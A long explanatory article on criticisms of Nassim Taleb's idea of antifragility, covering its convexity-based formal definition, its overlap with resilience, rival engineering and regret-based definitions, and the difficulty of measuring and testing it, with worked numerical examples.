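# Critiques of antifragility: vagueness, untestable claims and thin evidence

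## What Taleb means by antifragility

Antifragility is the property of gaining, on balance, from variation or shocks. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and a professor of risk engineering at New York University, coined the word in *Antifragility* (2011), a short essay for the website Edge. His book *Antifragile: Things That Gain from Disorder* followed in 2012. Taleb and the mathematician Raphael Douady also worked out a formal definition, which is much stricter than the everyday use of the word.

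Taleb argues that there is no common word for the opposite of "fragile". Most people would suggest "robust" or "unbreakable", but he thinks those words describe things that withstand rough treatment, like a parcel of bricks that needs no label. The opposite of a parcel of glasses marked "fragile" would be one whose contents improve with rough treatment, and the sender would mark it "please mishandle".

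### Fragile, robust, antifragile

Taleb sorts things into three categories, the fragile, the robust and the antifragile. A glass on a table is fragile, because disturbance can only make it worse. A rock is robust, because it stays much the same whatever happens around it. Taleb's emblem for the antifragile is the Hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grew two heads for each one cut off. The Phoenix is only robust, because it rises from its ashes as the same bird. Taleb also treats "resilient" as a kind of robust, using it for things that resist shocks and stay as they were, though ecologists use the word more broadly.

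One fall from a foot damages a cup more than twelve falls from an inch. Taleb makes this point in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (2012), a draft chapter of the book, and argues that everything fragile must behave this way. Small shocks vastly outnumber large ones. The earth, for example, has about 8,000 tremors a day below magnitude 2. If harm grew in strict proportion to the size of the shock, the small shocks would add up and the cup would have broken long ago. So in anything fragile that is still in one piece, harm must grow faster than the shock does. This argument seems right for cups and bridges but is less convincing for bodies, which heal and so could survive small shocks even if harm were strictly proportional to their size.

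Taleb's usual example of something antifragile is the option, a contract that gives the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. In *How Things Gain from Disorder* (2013), a talk at Stanford, Taleb retells Aristotle's story of the philosopher Thales, who put down a little money for the use of olive presses before the harvest. A poor harvest would have cost Thales only his deposit, but the harvest was rich and he made a fortune. Aristotle credited a forecast from the stars, while Taleb credits the structure of the bet, which Thales could have lost many times without much harm. Trial and error has the same structure, provided the losses from errors stay small.

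In Taleb's account, evolution is antifragile because the population gains even as individual animals die. It is less clear what varies. In the 2011 essay it is the offspring, and selection acts on their differences. In the paper with Douady it is the environment, whose swings favour hardy species over those that depend on particular conditions. These are different claims, so "evolution is antifragile" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one is meant.

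Exercise is the most familiar example of antifragility. Taleb writes that lifting a hundred pounds once builds more muscle than lifting fifty pounds twice, and far more than lifting one pound a hundred times. Too heavy a weight would injure the lifter, and Taleb qualifies the claim with "up to a point", as he does his claim about evolution.

### Convex and concave responses

Taleb describes all these cases by the shape of a curve. The input (the weight on the bar, the height of the fall, the price of oil) is on the horizontal axis and the result is on the vertical axis, with better results higher up. The curve is convex where equal steps up and down from an input give a better result, on average, than the input itself does, and concave where they give a worse one. Taleb's mnemonic is that a convex curve looks like a smile and a concave curve like a frown.

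Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a long essay on *Antifragile*, explains the idea with a hypothetical option that costs $1 and gives the right to buy a barrel of oil for $10 next year. If oil ends at $8, the buyer lets the option lapse and loses $1. If oil ends at $12, the buyer buys the barrel for $10, sells it for $12 and makes $1 after paying for the option. If the two prices are equally likely, the average profit is zero.

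Now suppose oil ends at either $5 or $15, again with equal odds. At $5 the buyer still loses only $1. At $15 the buyer makes $5 on the barrel, or $4 after subtracting the $1. The average profit rises to $1.50. Oil is no more likely to rise than before, and its average price is still $10. The wider spread helps because the loss cannot exceed $1, while the gain keeps growing with the price.

| Oil ends at (equal odds) | Buyer of the option | Owner of a barrel bought at $10 | Seller of the option |
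|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for certain | −$1 | $0 | +$1 |
| $8 or $12 | −$1 or +$1, average $0 | −$2 or +$2, average $0 | +$1 or −$1, average $0 |
| $5 or $15 | −$1 or +$4, average +$1.50 | −$5 or +$5, average $0 | +$1 or −$4, average −$1.50 |

The buyer's response is convex and the seller's is its concave mirror image, so whatever the buyer gains from wider swings, the seller loses. The owner of the barrel has a straight-line response, so wider swings make the owner's results vary more without changing the average.

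The table is an example of Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. For a convex function f and an uncertain quantity X, the average of f(X) is at least as large as f at the average of X. Here the average price is always $10. The buyer would lose $1 at exactly that price, but averages $0 or $1.50 when the price is uncertain. If oil ends d dollars above or below $10, the average profit is d/2 − 1, so each extra dollar of swing adds fifty cents. *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems* (2024) describes Taleb's idea in the same terms, saying that a bet on the extremes has a higher expected return than a bet on the middle when the payoff is convex.

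This example assumes the option costs $1 throughout. A seller who expected wider swings would charge more, so the example shows why those swings are valuable to the buyer, but not whether buying options is a good deal.

The curve also has to bend within the range of the variation. When oil is at $30, the buyer of the same option makes $19. At $25 the buyer makes $14 and at $35 makes $24, which also averages $19. These swings don't change the average because the curve bends at $10, well below them. Physical systems have a further limit. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that no system of finite capacity can stay convex for ever larger shocks, because a big enough shock exhausts any buffer. The paper concludes that antifragility is always relative to a stated class of shocks and a stated range of sizes.

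In *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, a 2013 letter to *Nature*, Taleb described fragility as an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor and antifragility as the opposite, a convex response that brings more benefit than harm. He was answering a review by the writer Michael Shermer, and objected that the relation between convexity and disorder is mathematical and does not depend on empirical data. He is right about the relation, because any response that is convex over the range in question gains on average from spread. But this does not establish whether a particular company or muscle responds that way.

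### The formal definition

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, begin with losses. (*Quantitative Finance* published the journal version, Taleb and Douady (2013).) They define fragility as the sensitivity of expected losses beyond a threshold to the spread of the lower side of the distribution. The definition takes a handful of symbols, which are easiest to follow with someone who owns a barrel of oil:

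- X is the uncertain quantity, here the price of the barrel. Its probability density is f, and a parameter λ sets how wide f is.
- Ω is a fixed centre from which to measure gains and losses, here $10.
- K is the threshold, a level below Ω that the analyst picks as the point where losses become serious. Say $6.
- s⁻ is the left semi-deviation, the average amount by which X falls short of Ω, counting zero whenever X ends above Ω. In symbols, s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx over all x below Ω.
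- ξ is the same integral over x below K only. It is the part of the average shortfall that comes from the serious losses.
- V = ∂ξ/∂s⁻ is the amount by which ξ grows for each small unit of growth in s⁻. This is the fragility of X at K.

If the price follows a normal distribution around $10 with a standard deviation of $2, for example, s⁻ is about 80 cents and ξ about 11 cents. Raising the standard deviation by a tenth, to $2.20, also raises the ordinary shortfall s⁻ by a tenth, to 88 cents, but it raises ξ by more than half, to 17 cents. Over that step V is about 0.75. An analyst who gets the spread slightly wrong will get the serious losses badly wrong, which is the danger Taleb and Douady want the measure to detect.

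They use ξ rather than the probability of falling below K because that probability doesn't measure how bad the fall is. They also warn that V depends on K, so one exposure can be more fragile than another at a mild threshold but much less fragile at a severe one.

People can examine how a coffee cup responds to an outside source of stress, but usually nobody knows the probability distribution of the damage. So Taleb and Douady write Y = φ(X), where X is now the outside source, Y the result for the object and φ the response. They then prove that Y is more fragile than X exactly when a certain weighted sum of the curvature of φ over the loss side is negative. Roughly, a response that is concave around the threshold adds fragility. This theorem links fragility to the smile and the frown, and it is the basis of their detection heuristic, which tests a response by moving an input up and down by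 equal amounts.

Antifragility takes some further symbols for the gain side. The right semi-deviation s⁺ is the average amount by which X exceeds Ω. L and H are the lower and upper ends of a stated range above Ω, ξ⁺ is the part of s⁺ that comes from outcomes between L and H, and W = ∂ξ⁺/∂s⁺ is the gain-side counterpart of V. A payoff Y = φ(X) is antifragile over that range if it meets two conditions:

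1. On the loss side, the fragility V of Y stays at or below some bound b for every threshold below the centre.
2. On the gain side, W for Y (the response of Y's gains within the range to the spread of X) is at least a times W for X.

The constant a is the right semi-deviation of Y divided by that of X, and it only corrects for scale. If Y doubles every movement of X, the two sides of the gain condition are equal. Anything above equality means gains in the range grow more than proportionally as the spread widens.

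The oil option meets the definition of antifragility. Below $10 the buyer loses $1 whatever the price, so V is zero. Above $10 the profit rises dollar for dollar with oil, which meets the gain condition with equality. The option is therefore antifragile because its two sides differ, and its gains do not need to accelerate.

Whether something counts as antifragile depends heavily on b. In the related definition of robustness, Taleb and Douady describe b as a negligible amount, which the analyst judges subjectively and in context. It has to be small. For the plain barrel with a normally distributed price, V never exceeds about 1.21 at any threshold, so an analyst who accepted a b of 1.3 would have to call the barrel itself antifragile.

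Because of this division into a loss side and a gain side, Taleb and Douady say that antifragility needs at least two figures, while fragility needs only one. Suppose someone owns both the barrel and the option. At $5 the owner loses $6 and at $15 gains $9, for an average gain of $1.50. At $1 the owner loses $10 and at $19 gains $17, which raises the average to $3.50. The position is convex, so its average gain rises as the price swings widen. But an owner with only $8 to lose would be bankrupt at $1, and a single figure for the average benefit from wider swings would not show that risk.

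In their classification of payoffs, large possible gains never make up for large possible losses. A payoff is fragile if it has fat tails on both sides, meaning that extreme gains and extreme losses are both relatively likely. It is robust if both tails are thin, and antifragile only if the loss tail is thin and the gain tail is fatter. Taleb and West (2022) keep to this reading in *Working With Convex Responses*, which applies the idea to cancer treatment, writing that "to do well one must first survive". They add that antifragility holds for a single random variable and over a specific range of variation, so a system can be antifragile to one kind of disturbance and fragile to another.

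Critics argue that the idea is loosely defined, overlaps with what others already called resilience, is difficult to test and measure, and relies on anecdote.

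## Deciding what a claim of antifragility says

Critics who call antifragility vague are mostly looking at the book's examples rather than the formal definition. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asks whether options, evolution and exercise have anything in common. He thinks a category containing all three wouldn't be very helpful if each is antifragile for its own reasons. Taleb also applies the word to taxi drivers, the Mafia, Seneca, small restaurants and ancient Phoenicia.

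Taleb classes Spartan hoplites, heavy infantry who fought in close ranks, as antifragile and bloggers as fragile. Alexander replies that hoplites needed flat, open ground and a slow enemy straight ahead, and that a single break in the ranks would doom them, whereas his own readership soared during Trump's election, the Black Lives Matter protests and the coronavirus pandemic. This is a good counterexample, but not proof. It shows that crises bring a blogger readers. To gain from variation in Taleb's sense, the blog would also have to gain more readers in a crisis than it loses in a quiet spell, and Alexander gives no figures.

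Alexander also suspects that "antifragile" sometimes just means "good". A terminal cancer patient has little to lose from an experimental drug and much to gain, so very sick people ought to count as antifragile and healthy people as fragile. He doesn't recall Taleb ever describing them that way, and guesses that doing so would make the word less flattering.

The finance economist Eric Falkenstein, who reviewed the book on Falkenblog in November 2012, makes the related point that something can be good without favorable curvature. Being nice to strangers has a large possible downside but is a good default, and brushing your teeth is good for you even though it has almost no curvature.

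### Hormesis, options and Taleb's reply

Falkenstein's more serious charge is that Taleb contradicts himself. He says the book illustrates antifragility with hormesis (benefit from small doses of something harmful in large ones) and with holding options, then denies that it is either. He makes the charge in one sentence and doesn't cite the passages. Still, hormesis and convexity are different things, as an invented drug shows. Suppose a dose x gives a benefit of 4x − x². Doses of 0, 1 and 2 give benefits of 0, 3 and 4, and any dose above 4 does harm, so this is hormesis. But a steady dose of 1 gives a benefit of 3 each time, while alternating between 0 and 2 gives an average of only 2, so the patient benefits from the drug but loses from variation in the dose.

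*(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (Taleb, 2018) instead draws hormesis as an S-shaped curve, convex at low doses and concave at higher ones. The curve starts out flat, so doubling a tiny dose more than doubles its effect. Taleb thinks few medical responses start out straight or concave, like the invented drug's, but he doesn't rule them out. If he is right about the usual shape, hormesis brings antifragility at low doses and fragility at higher ones. Someone could then say without contradiction that antifragility both is and isn't hormesis, but only by stating the doses.

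Taleb's best-known defence is that reviewers overlook convexity. After the political scientist David Runciman reviewed the book for the Guardian, Taleb replied in *Letter to the Editor of the Guardian Book Review Section* that the rules of thumb he recommends have to be convex, and that Runciman had therefore "missed the central idea of the book". In a postscript, Taleb counts 607 references in the book to convexity and related concepts such as optionality and asymmetry.

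This answers about half of Alexander's question. Options, muscles and evolving populations can all have convex responses even though the causes are unrelated, much as bacteria and savings accounts can both grow exponentially. The shared shape is useful because the same calculation applies to each. But practical knowledge of one doesn't carry over to the others, so understanding why an option buyer's loss stops at $1 doesn't help anyone work out how long a muscle needs to rest.

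The reply doesn't support the hoplite example, because counting mentions of convexity doesn't show that hoplites gain from variation. The example also fails Taleb's own standard. He requires the response to variation to be precise, "nothing vague", such as a difference in life expectancy or an index of health, and accepts that the analysis cannot apply where nobody can express the response as a quantity. By that rule, hoplites and bloggers are neither fragile nor antifragile until someone chooses an outcome to measure. The charge of vagueness therefore holds for examples like these, though not for Taleb's definition.

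### The overlap with resilience

In the same 2018 paper, Taleb writes that he meant "antifragile" to be more precise than "the vague 'resilient'". In the book, something resilient merely "stays the same".

*Making Sense of Resilience* (Cañizares, Copeland and Doorn, 2021) calls this a static view that neglects the range of meanings researchers give resilience. The view fits robustness and is fairly close to engineering resilience, the speed with which a system returns to its earlier state. But the ecologist C. S. Holling was already arguing against the engineering view in the 1970s. He thought that managers who try to remove every disturbance cause worse problems later. For example, when crews become very good at suppressing forest fires, fuel builds up until a fire starts that they can't control. Alexander uses the same example to explain Taleb's case against bailing out failing companies.

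Holling's 1973 definition of ecological resilience is about persistence, a system's ability to absorb disturbance while the relationships between its populations hold. One of his cases was the spruce budworm, an insect whose outbreaks strip northern forests but also drive the alternation of tree species, which helps renew the forest. In 1978 Holling went further and described resilience as an ability "to absorb and utilize (or even benefit from) change". Cañizares and colleagues treat this as close to a synonym for antifragility.

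The overlap is real but easy to overstate. Holling's 1978 phrase comes from a work on environmental management, where it describes how people should relate to nature. To bring the 1973 definition into line with it, Cañizares and colleagues have to add a clause about adaptability, and they concede that Holling was often vague or ambiguous. Benefiting from change also doesn't imply a convex response. A forest might benefit from fire and still do worse with a mixture of tiny and enormous fires than with steady medium ones. Taleb's claim to novelty rests on combining Holling's informal idea that disturbance can improve a system with Jensen's inequality, which is older still.

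Dave Snowden, a management consultant, thinks the dispute is largely about words. In The Cynefin Co's *Comfort & resilience* (2021), he compares a sea wall with a salt marsh. The wall is robust because it keeps the land dry without changing, but it fails catastrophically if the sea rises past the height its builders planned for. The marsh is resilient because its sandbanks and plants shift as it soaks up floodwater, and it never releases the water all at once. Snowden says Taleb uses "resilient" where he would use "robust". In Snowden's vocabulary, antifragile systems are a subset of resilient ones. His earlier post *The "R" words* describes antifragility as the type of resilience in which stress improves the system.

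This works well for marshes and companies, which have to survive to improve, but less well for options, since few people would call an option resilient when it expires worthless.

Snowden also gives a reason to keep the two words apart, perhaps without intending to. He worries that people will rank antifragile systems above all others and assume that change is always for the better. In a catastrophe, a system may not be able to get stronger, and then it matters more whether it can survive by becoming different. A manager who calls both abilities "antifragility" could easily plan for growth when the realistic aim is survival.

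Aven (2015), in *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications*, makes a more direct case for the word, arguing that it improves risk analysis by drawing attention to how risk and performance change over time. Some variation, uncertainty and risk now may be necessary for high performance later, so an analyst who only tries to minimise today's risk can make things worse. This argument is compatible with the ecologists' complaint, because an idea can be useful to risk analysts even though Holling urged something similar on environmental managers decades earlier.

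Cañizares and colleagues still see one difference, which is that Holling's resilience is both social and ecological. It is an ability of societies, and it depends on people acting to preserve a similar ability in ecosystems. Antifragility has no such tie to nature. This is a good reason for conservationists to keep the word "resilience", but it doesn't show what "antifragility" adds. The clearest addition is convexity, meaning that average results improve as shocks become more uneven, which "resilience" doesn't cover. If a speaker would be equally happy to say "ecologically resilient", then "antifragile" is probably only a new label.

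### A second meaning

Many engineers and computer scientists now use "antifragile" differently, for a system that copes better with disturbances as it experiences more of them. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, where one working group defined antifragility as "the ability of a system to self-improve its resilience over (run)time". Another group described it informally as the first derivative of resilience, the rate at which resilience changes. *RESMETRIC* (2025), which presents a tool for measuring resilience, uses the same meaning.

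The working group stressed that an antifragile system in this sense need not be resilient. A system that recovers in ten hours, then nine, then eight would count as antifragile even if its users need it back within one hour. Snowden takes the opposite position, that everything antifragile is already resilient.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, propose another definition based on improvement over time, this one for AI safety. An AI system acts on an imperfect model of its surroundings, and its developers revise that model as they discover new attacks and failures. Let Δₜ be the gap at revision t, averaged over the system's attempts, between what it achieves and what the best available way of acting would achieve. The regret after T revisions is the average gap so far:

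R(T) = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) / T

The system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if R(T) rises. Taleb and Douady's definition instead concerns how the distribution of a payoff responds to volatility. Jin and Lee think that definition captures sensitivity to risk at a single step but leaves out attackers who adapt and models that developers keep revising.

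That fairly describes what the older definition leaves out, but the new one also has problems. The formula doesn't measure volatility, so a system that improves through routine training in calm conditions would count as antifragile. Because regret is a running average, it can also fall while the system is getting worse. If the gaps are 10, 2 and 4, the averages are 10, 6 and about 5.3, so regret falls at each step even though the last revision doubled the gap.

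Readers can't tell from a publication's date which meaning of "antifragility" it uses. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) keeps Taleb's sense and uses "resilient" for systems whose performance returns to its earlier level within an acceptable time. *Antifragility in complex dynamical systems* (2024), a review, uses "antifragility" both for the shape of a system's response and for the effects of feedback control.

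### An option and a service

Something can be antifragile in Taleb's sense without learning from stress. The hypothetical oil option from earlier is an example. After a year of wild prices, the contract would respond to the next swing exactly as it did to the first.

Suppose an online service has three identical outages and recovers in 60 minutes, then 40, then 30. It is getting better at recovering. At the start, an outage cost the company $1,000 if it hit 10% of users, $4,000 if it hit 20% and $9,000 if it hit 30%. Faster recovery has since halved these costs to $500, $2,000 and $4,500. Two outages at 20% now cost $2,000 each, while one at 10% and one at 30% cost $2,500 on average. Variation in outage size still increases the company's losses, because losses still rise faster than the size of the outage.

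| Meaning of "antifragile" | The option | The service |
|---|---|---|
| Average result improves with wider swings (Taleb) | Yes | No, uneven outages cost more |
| Resilience improves over time (the Dagstuhl working group) | No, the contract never changes | Yes, from 60 minutes to 30 |

The service would also count as antifragile under the regret-based definition, provided the best achievable recovery time stayed the same. If that time were 20 minutes, the gaps between actual and best recovery times would be 40, 20 and 10 minutes, and their running average would fall from 40 to 30 to about 23.

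In *Beyond Resilience*, a paper on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026) try to combine the two meanings. They require a system both to benefit on average from variation within set limits and to perform better under the same stress after adapting than before. This stricter standard is sensible for power stations, but neither the service nor the option, Taleb's own standard example, meets it.

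A manager who hears that the service is "antifragile" might decide that larger outages are harmless, even though the company still loses disproportionately from them. Three recoveries are also thin evidence of a trend. One of the Dagstuhl groups wanted to compare periods long enough to contain a statistically meaningful number of disruptions.

### What a clear claim must name

A reader can check a claim of antifragility only if it specifies the outcome, the stressor, the range of stressor sizes, the time period, and whether part of the system or the whole system gains.

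Leaving the outcome out of a claim of antifragility can reverse its meaning. Taleb and West call a tumour's cell population antifragile when uneven doses of a drug shrink it more than even doses with the same total, although this benefits the patient and kills the cells. "Evolution gains from disorder" has a similar problem. Alexander points out that animals in a constant climate become very good at living in that climate, while animals in a changeable one become good at handling change. Each population would outcompete the other in its own climate, so the claim needs to say what the animals get better at.

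A claim of antifragility should specify both the stressor and its range, because the stress that strengthens bones can also break them, as The Cynefin Co notes. The time period matters too, since a benefit may take time to appear or may depend on what happens in the meantime. Taleb defines convexity over a set range of doses and a set time period. He warns that studies of Ramadan fasting need careful reading because the fasts last only 12 to 17 hours and may come with overeating.

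Gains to the whole can also come at the expense of the parts. In Alexander's summary of Taleb, individual start-ups and city states are fragile, while the larger system grows stronger as the weak ones fail. Burton and colleagues similarly distinguish an autonomous car from its fleet, since a crash that destroys one car may provide data that helps the others. If engineers repaired the online service between outages, the system that improved itself was the software together with its staff, not the software alone. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* considers designs that gain from variation by harming some of the people they serve, and proposes minimum standards of fairness to rule them out.

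"Bloggers are fragile" leaves out almost all of these things. A testable version might be that one particular blog gets more page views over a year when the same amount of political news arrives in a few big crises than when it arrives evenly, as long as no crisis is big enough to take the site offline.

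## Testing whether a system is antifragile

A claim that names its outcome, stressor and range ought to be testable, but Falkenstein doubts that Taleb's formula for fragility allows this. In his review on Falkenblog, he objects that the formula contains "a couple of subjective parameters" that nobody could show to be wrong. One is K, the loss threshold the analyst chooses. The other is "the density of alpha", where alpha is an input the modeller is unsure about, such as next year's unemployment rate, and its density describes how likely each value is. Taleb holds that nobody can estimate the probability of a Black Swan, his name for a rare event with enormous consequences. Falkenstein argues that, if so, nobody can check a formula that needs such probabilities.

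Taleb wrote his letter to *Nature* in reply to a different critic, but it also addresses this criticism. He writes that measuring an item's fragility doesn't require its history, its statistics or a forecast of rare events, only an assessment of whether the item "is accelerating towards harm or benefit". For example, someone can drop cups from one foot and from two feet and compare the damage without knowing how often cups fall.

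This answers part of the charge. No data could refute the theorem about convex responses, but the claim that a particular system responds convexly over a particular range can easily be false. Testing whether harm accelerates requires measuring it at several levels of stress, so Taleb still needs data, but on how the system responds rather than on how often shocks occur. The claim becomes impossible to refute only if nobody fixes the range in advance, because a defender can then blame any bad result on too large a shock.

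K is less of a problem than Falkenstein suggests. The tester chooses it to suit the question, as an engineer might choose to test a bridge at forty tonnes. The probabilities matter more. If the response is convex across the whole range, swings around the average input can't lower the average result, however likely each swing is. But if it is convex in some places and concave in others, the effect of the swings depends on their probabilities, and Falkenstein is right that someone has to know them at least roughly.

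### The detection heuristic

Taleb and Douady turn the idea of acceleration into a procedure, the detection heuristic, which doesn't need a probability distribution. Their example is an imaginary government that expects unemployment to average 9% over the next three years. At that rate, its economic model gives a deficit of 200 billion in the local currency. But over three-year periods, unemployment has typically moved by one percentage point. An analyst would proceed as follows:

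1. Find the inputs that matter, by changing each one by a realistic amount and seeing whether the result changes much. If it does, and the forecast treats that input as fixed, Taleb and Douady would already declare the risk "grossly mismeasured". This forecast fails here, because it treats 9% as certain.
2. Move the input up and down by equal amounts. At 8% unemployment the deficit is 75 billion, and at 10% it is 550 billion.
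3. Compare the average of these two results with the result in the middle. The average is 312.5 billion, so a forecast made at 9% understates the expected deficit by 112.5 billion.
4. Repeat with larger steps, to see whether the average stays on the same side of the middle result.

One point less unemployment saves 125 billion, while one point more costs 350 billion, so the budget is fragile to unemployment. The 112.5 billion figure assumes that unemployment is equally likely to be 8% or 10%. If the deficit at 10% had been 300 billion, the average would have been 187.5 billion, and the budget would have gained slightly from swings in unemployment. The heuristic can therefore show that a claim is wrong, as any real test must be able to do.

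Taleb and Douady report the comparison as a ratio, H, of the average result to the middle one. Here H is about 1.56, and a value of 1 would mean that swings make no difference. Subtracting the middle result from the average is safer, because the ratio can mislead when one of them is a loss. For the oil option, an average profit of $1.50 with wide swings and a loss of $1 with none give an H of −1.5, well below 1, even though the swings help the buyer. The reader also has to know whether the figures are costs or benefits, since an H above 1 means that swings do harm if the figures are deficits but help if they are profits.

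The same check works for banks. If a bank reports its losses after a 15% fall in the stock market, Taleb and Douady would ask it to repeat the calculation for falls of 10% and 20%. If losses grow more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, they are accelerating, and larger falls would probably cause even worse losses. They mention Dexia, a bank that got into financial trouble a few days after passing a stress test. They also say that the check outperforms all other common measures of risk, but their paper doesn't compare them on data.

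### Limits of the heuristic

Taleb and Douady complain that banks choose stress-test levels arbitrarily and can't work out the right level from past losses. Their own measure has a similar weakness, since it depends on the choice of K. Testing at increasingly severe levels helps, but someone still has to decide where to stop.

Estimating extreme losses from moderate ones requires further assumptions. Taleb and Douady describe "paradoxical effects" in which the tail of a distribution first fattens and then thins as the spread increases, so that the measured fragility is too high. It can also be too low, which is more dangerous. They rule these effects out by assuming some regularity, for example that the true distribution is wider than the assumed one at every percentile, or narrower at every percentile. Falkenstein's charge is strongest here, because nobody can check that the tail is regular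 if the probability of the rarest events can't be estimated.

Taleb and Douady acknowledge that the heuristic can't detect a variable that the model leaves out. Their example is an option price that ignores credit risk, the chance that the other party won't pay. They play this down, arguing that modellers tend to include too much rather than too little. But the heuristic would still fail the government if its deficit depended mainly on a banking crisis that its model ignored.

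The three deficits also come from the government's own model, which may be wrong. Taleb and Douady compare a bad model to an inaccurate ruler, which can't measure a child's height but can show that the child is growing. That works only if the ruler's error is about the same along its whole length. If the true deficit at 10% unemployment were 325 billion rather than 550 billion, the average would be exactly 200 billion and the apparent fragility would disappear.

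Even correct measurements can mislead if they cover too narrow a range. Suppose an athlete's benefit from training is 3 points at 8 hours a week, 5 points at 10 hours and 8 points at 12 hours. Alternating between 8 and 12 hours gives an average of 5.5 points, more than the 5 from a steady 10 hours, so the athlete seems to gain from uneven weeks. But if the benefit is 1 point at 4 hours and −10 at 16 hours, because so much training causes injuries, alternating between those gives an average of −4.5 points, which is worse than training 10 hours every week.

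Whether the athlete gains overall depends on how often the large swings come. Compared with a steady 10 hours, the athlete gains half a point on average from swings of two hours and loses 9.5 points from swings of six hours. The athlete breaks even if 5% of swings are large, gains 0.3 points on average if 2% are large, and loses 0.3 points if 8% are large. Telling 2% from 8% takes a long record, and for much rarer events there may be no adequate record.

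*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* lists how to estimate antifragility in the field as an open research question, because large shocks are rare in the data from pilot cities. The paper suggests drawing on stress testing and extreme value statistics. It also says that infrastructure research has so far borrowed the word "largely as rhetoric".

### Measures based on satisfaction

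Other researchers have looked for a measure that is easier to calculate. Pineda, Kim and Gershenson (2018), in *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction*, use a system's "satisfaction", the degree to which it has achieved its goals. They disturb the system and calculate a score, −Δσ × Δx, where Δσ is the change in satisfaction and Δx is the size of the disturbance. A negative score means that the system is antifragile.

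The researchers tried the measure on random Boolean networks, which are simple models of gene regulation. Each node is on or off, and a randomly chosen rule sets its next state based on the states of a fixed number of nodes. The networks have no obvious goal, so the researchers "arbitrarily" chose one, a balance between change and regularity. They defined satisfaction as 4E(1 − E), where E is the average unpredictability of the nodes, from 0 (frozen) to 1 (like coin tosses). Satisfaction is highest when E is one half. They then flipped some nodes at regular intervals and compared each network with an undisturbed copy.

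Networks with one input per node, which change little when left alone, were the most antifragile. Among networks of 100 nodes, those with two inputs per node gained from small disturbances but lost when more than about 20 nodes flipped at every step. Networks with three or more inputs never gained.

These results partly reflect the choice of goal. A nearly frozen network with an E of 0.1 has a satisfaction of 0.36. If random flips raise E to 0.3, satisfaction rises to 0.84, whether or not the flips do anything useful. A network that starts with an E of 0.5 already has the highest possible satisfaction, so flips cannot raise it.

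Pineda and colleagues also tested published models of seven biological systems. The models of immune cells, the mammalian cell cycle, heart development and gut bacteria gained from flips at every step. The model of a plant's cell cycle lost, while the models of cell death and tumour spread were robust to some disturbances and fragile to others. When the disturbances covered a wider range of sizes and frequencies, all seven models gained in at least some settings, and Pineda and colleagues call all seven systems antifragile in their abstract. That claim is too strong because it leaves out the settings in which the models lost, and because the tests were on models rather than living cells.

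Alatorre, Gershenson and Mateos (2020), in *Stocks and Cryptocurrencies*, applied the approach to real prices. They considered Taleb and Douady's definition too difficult to use with real data. They defined satisfaction as the change in an asset's price from one period to the next, and disturbance as the turbulence of the whole market, measured in four ways. The score is the average of their product, and a positive score now means antifragile.

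Across more than 7,000 US stocks, the scores had no linear correlation with any measure of performance. The best performers mostly had scores near zero, which counts as robust. Among about 1,800 cryptocurrencies, the more expensive ones tended to have higher scores. The stock data covered only companies still trading at the end of 2017, so many of the most fragile were probably missing.

A more basic problem is that the score can count an ordinary rise in price as a gain from turbulence. A stock that rose by the same amount every day would have a positive score, even though turbulence made no difference to it.

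Neither version tests for convexity, so neither measures antifragility in Taleb's sense. Increasing the dose of the invented drug from the discussion of hormesis from 0 to 1 raises the benefit from 0 to 3, so by the 2018 measure the patient would be antifragile to the drug, even though the patient loses from variation in the dose.

### Measures of improvement over time

*RESMETRIC* measures antifragility in its other main sense, rising resilience. The tool finds the dips in a record of a system's performance and calculates measures of resilience such as how low performance fell and how quickly it recovered. The antifragility score is 0 if resilience falls from each dip to the next, between 0 and 1 if it sometimes rises and sometimes falls, and 1 or more if it never falls, with higher scores for faster improvement.

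The developers tried the tool on accuracy records for four programs that identify gases in a pipeline, a task that gets harder as the sensors degrade. Three of the programs kept learning, while the other never updated after its first training. That program got worse over time and was always below 80% accuracy, yet it had the highest antifragility score. A different method of finding dips nearly doubled its score and gave two of the learning programs a score of 0. The third got no score because the tool found only one dip in its record. The developers call this approach to antifragility naive and say that more research is necessary.

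Jin (2024) argues in *Preparing for Black Swans* that observing one trajectory isn't enough to establish antifragility. A system might recover faster from its third shock because it has learned, or because the third shock was milder. Jin recommends controlled experiments that expose the system to different levels of stress, or realistic simulations where experiments aren't practical.

Jin also proposes a definition for systems that make a series of decisions in a changing environment. Such a system is antifragile if its regret, the total gap between its results and those of the best possible choices, grows less than proportionally as the environment becomes more volatile. For instance, regret might be 2 at a volatility of 4 and 4 at a volatility of 16. The system still falls further behind the best choices as volatility rises, so it "gains" only in a weak sense. But the definition is precise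 enough that claims based on it can be disproved. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can meet this kind of standard in the worst case, when changes are unpredictable or an adversary chooses them. Jin replies that real environments often contain patterns that an algorithm can exploit.

Flowerday and colleagues looked for evidence of antifragility in recordings from an industrial control testbed during 14 separate attacks. The sensor readings strayed less from normal, on average, in later attacks than in earlier ones (a rank correlation of −0.69). Learning by the system could produce this pattern, but so could milder later attacks, which can't be ruled out because the data didn't identify the types of attack. The recordings also include no deliberate change to the system followed by a retest. The researchers conclude that their data don't show that any system is antifragile.

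In their view, a valid test needs a limited, repeatable shock, a documented change to the system, and a second run in which the system does better. They admit that this is difficult in practice. There is often only one physical system, so engineers can't test the old version alongside the new one without a detailed simulation or a way to reverse the change.

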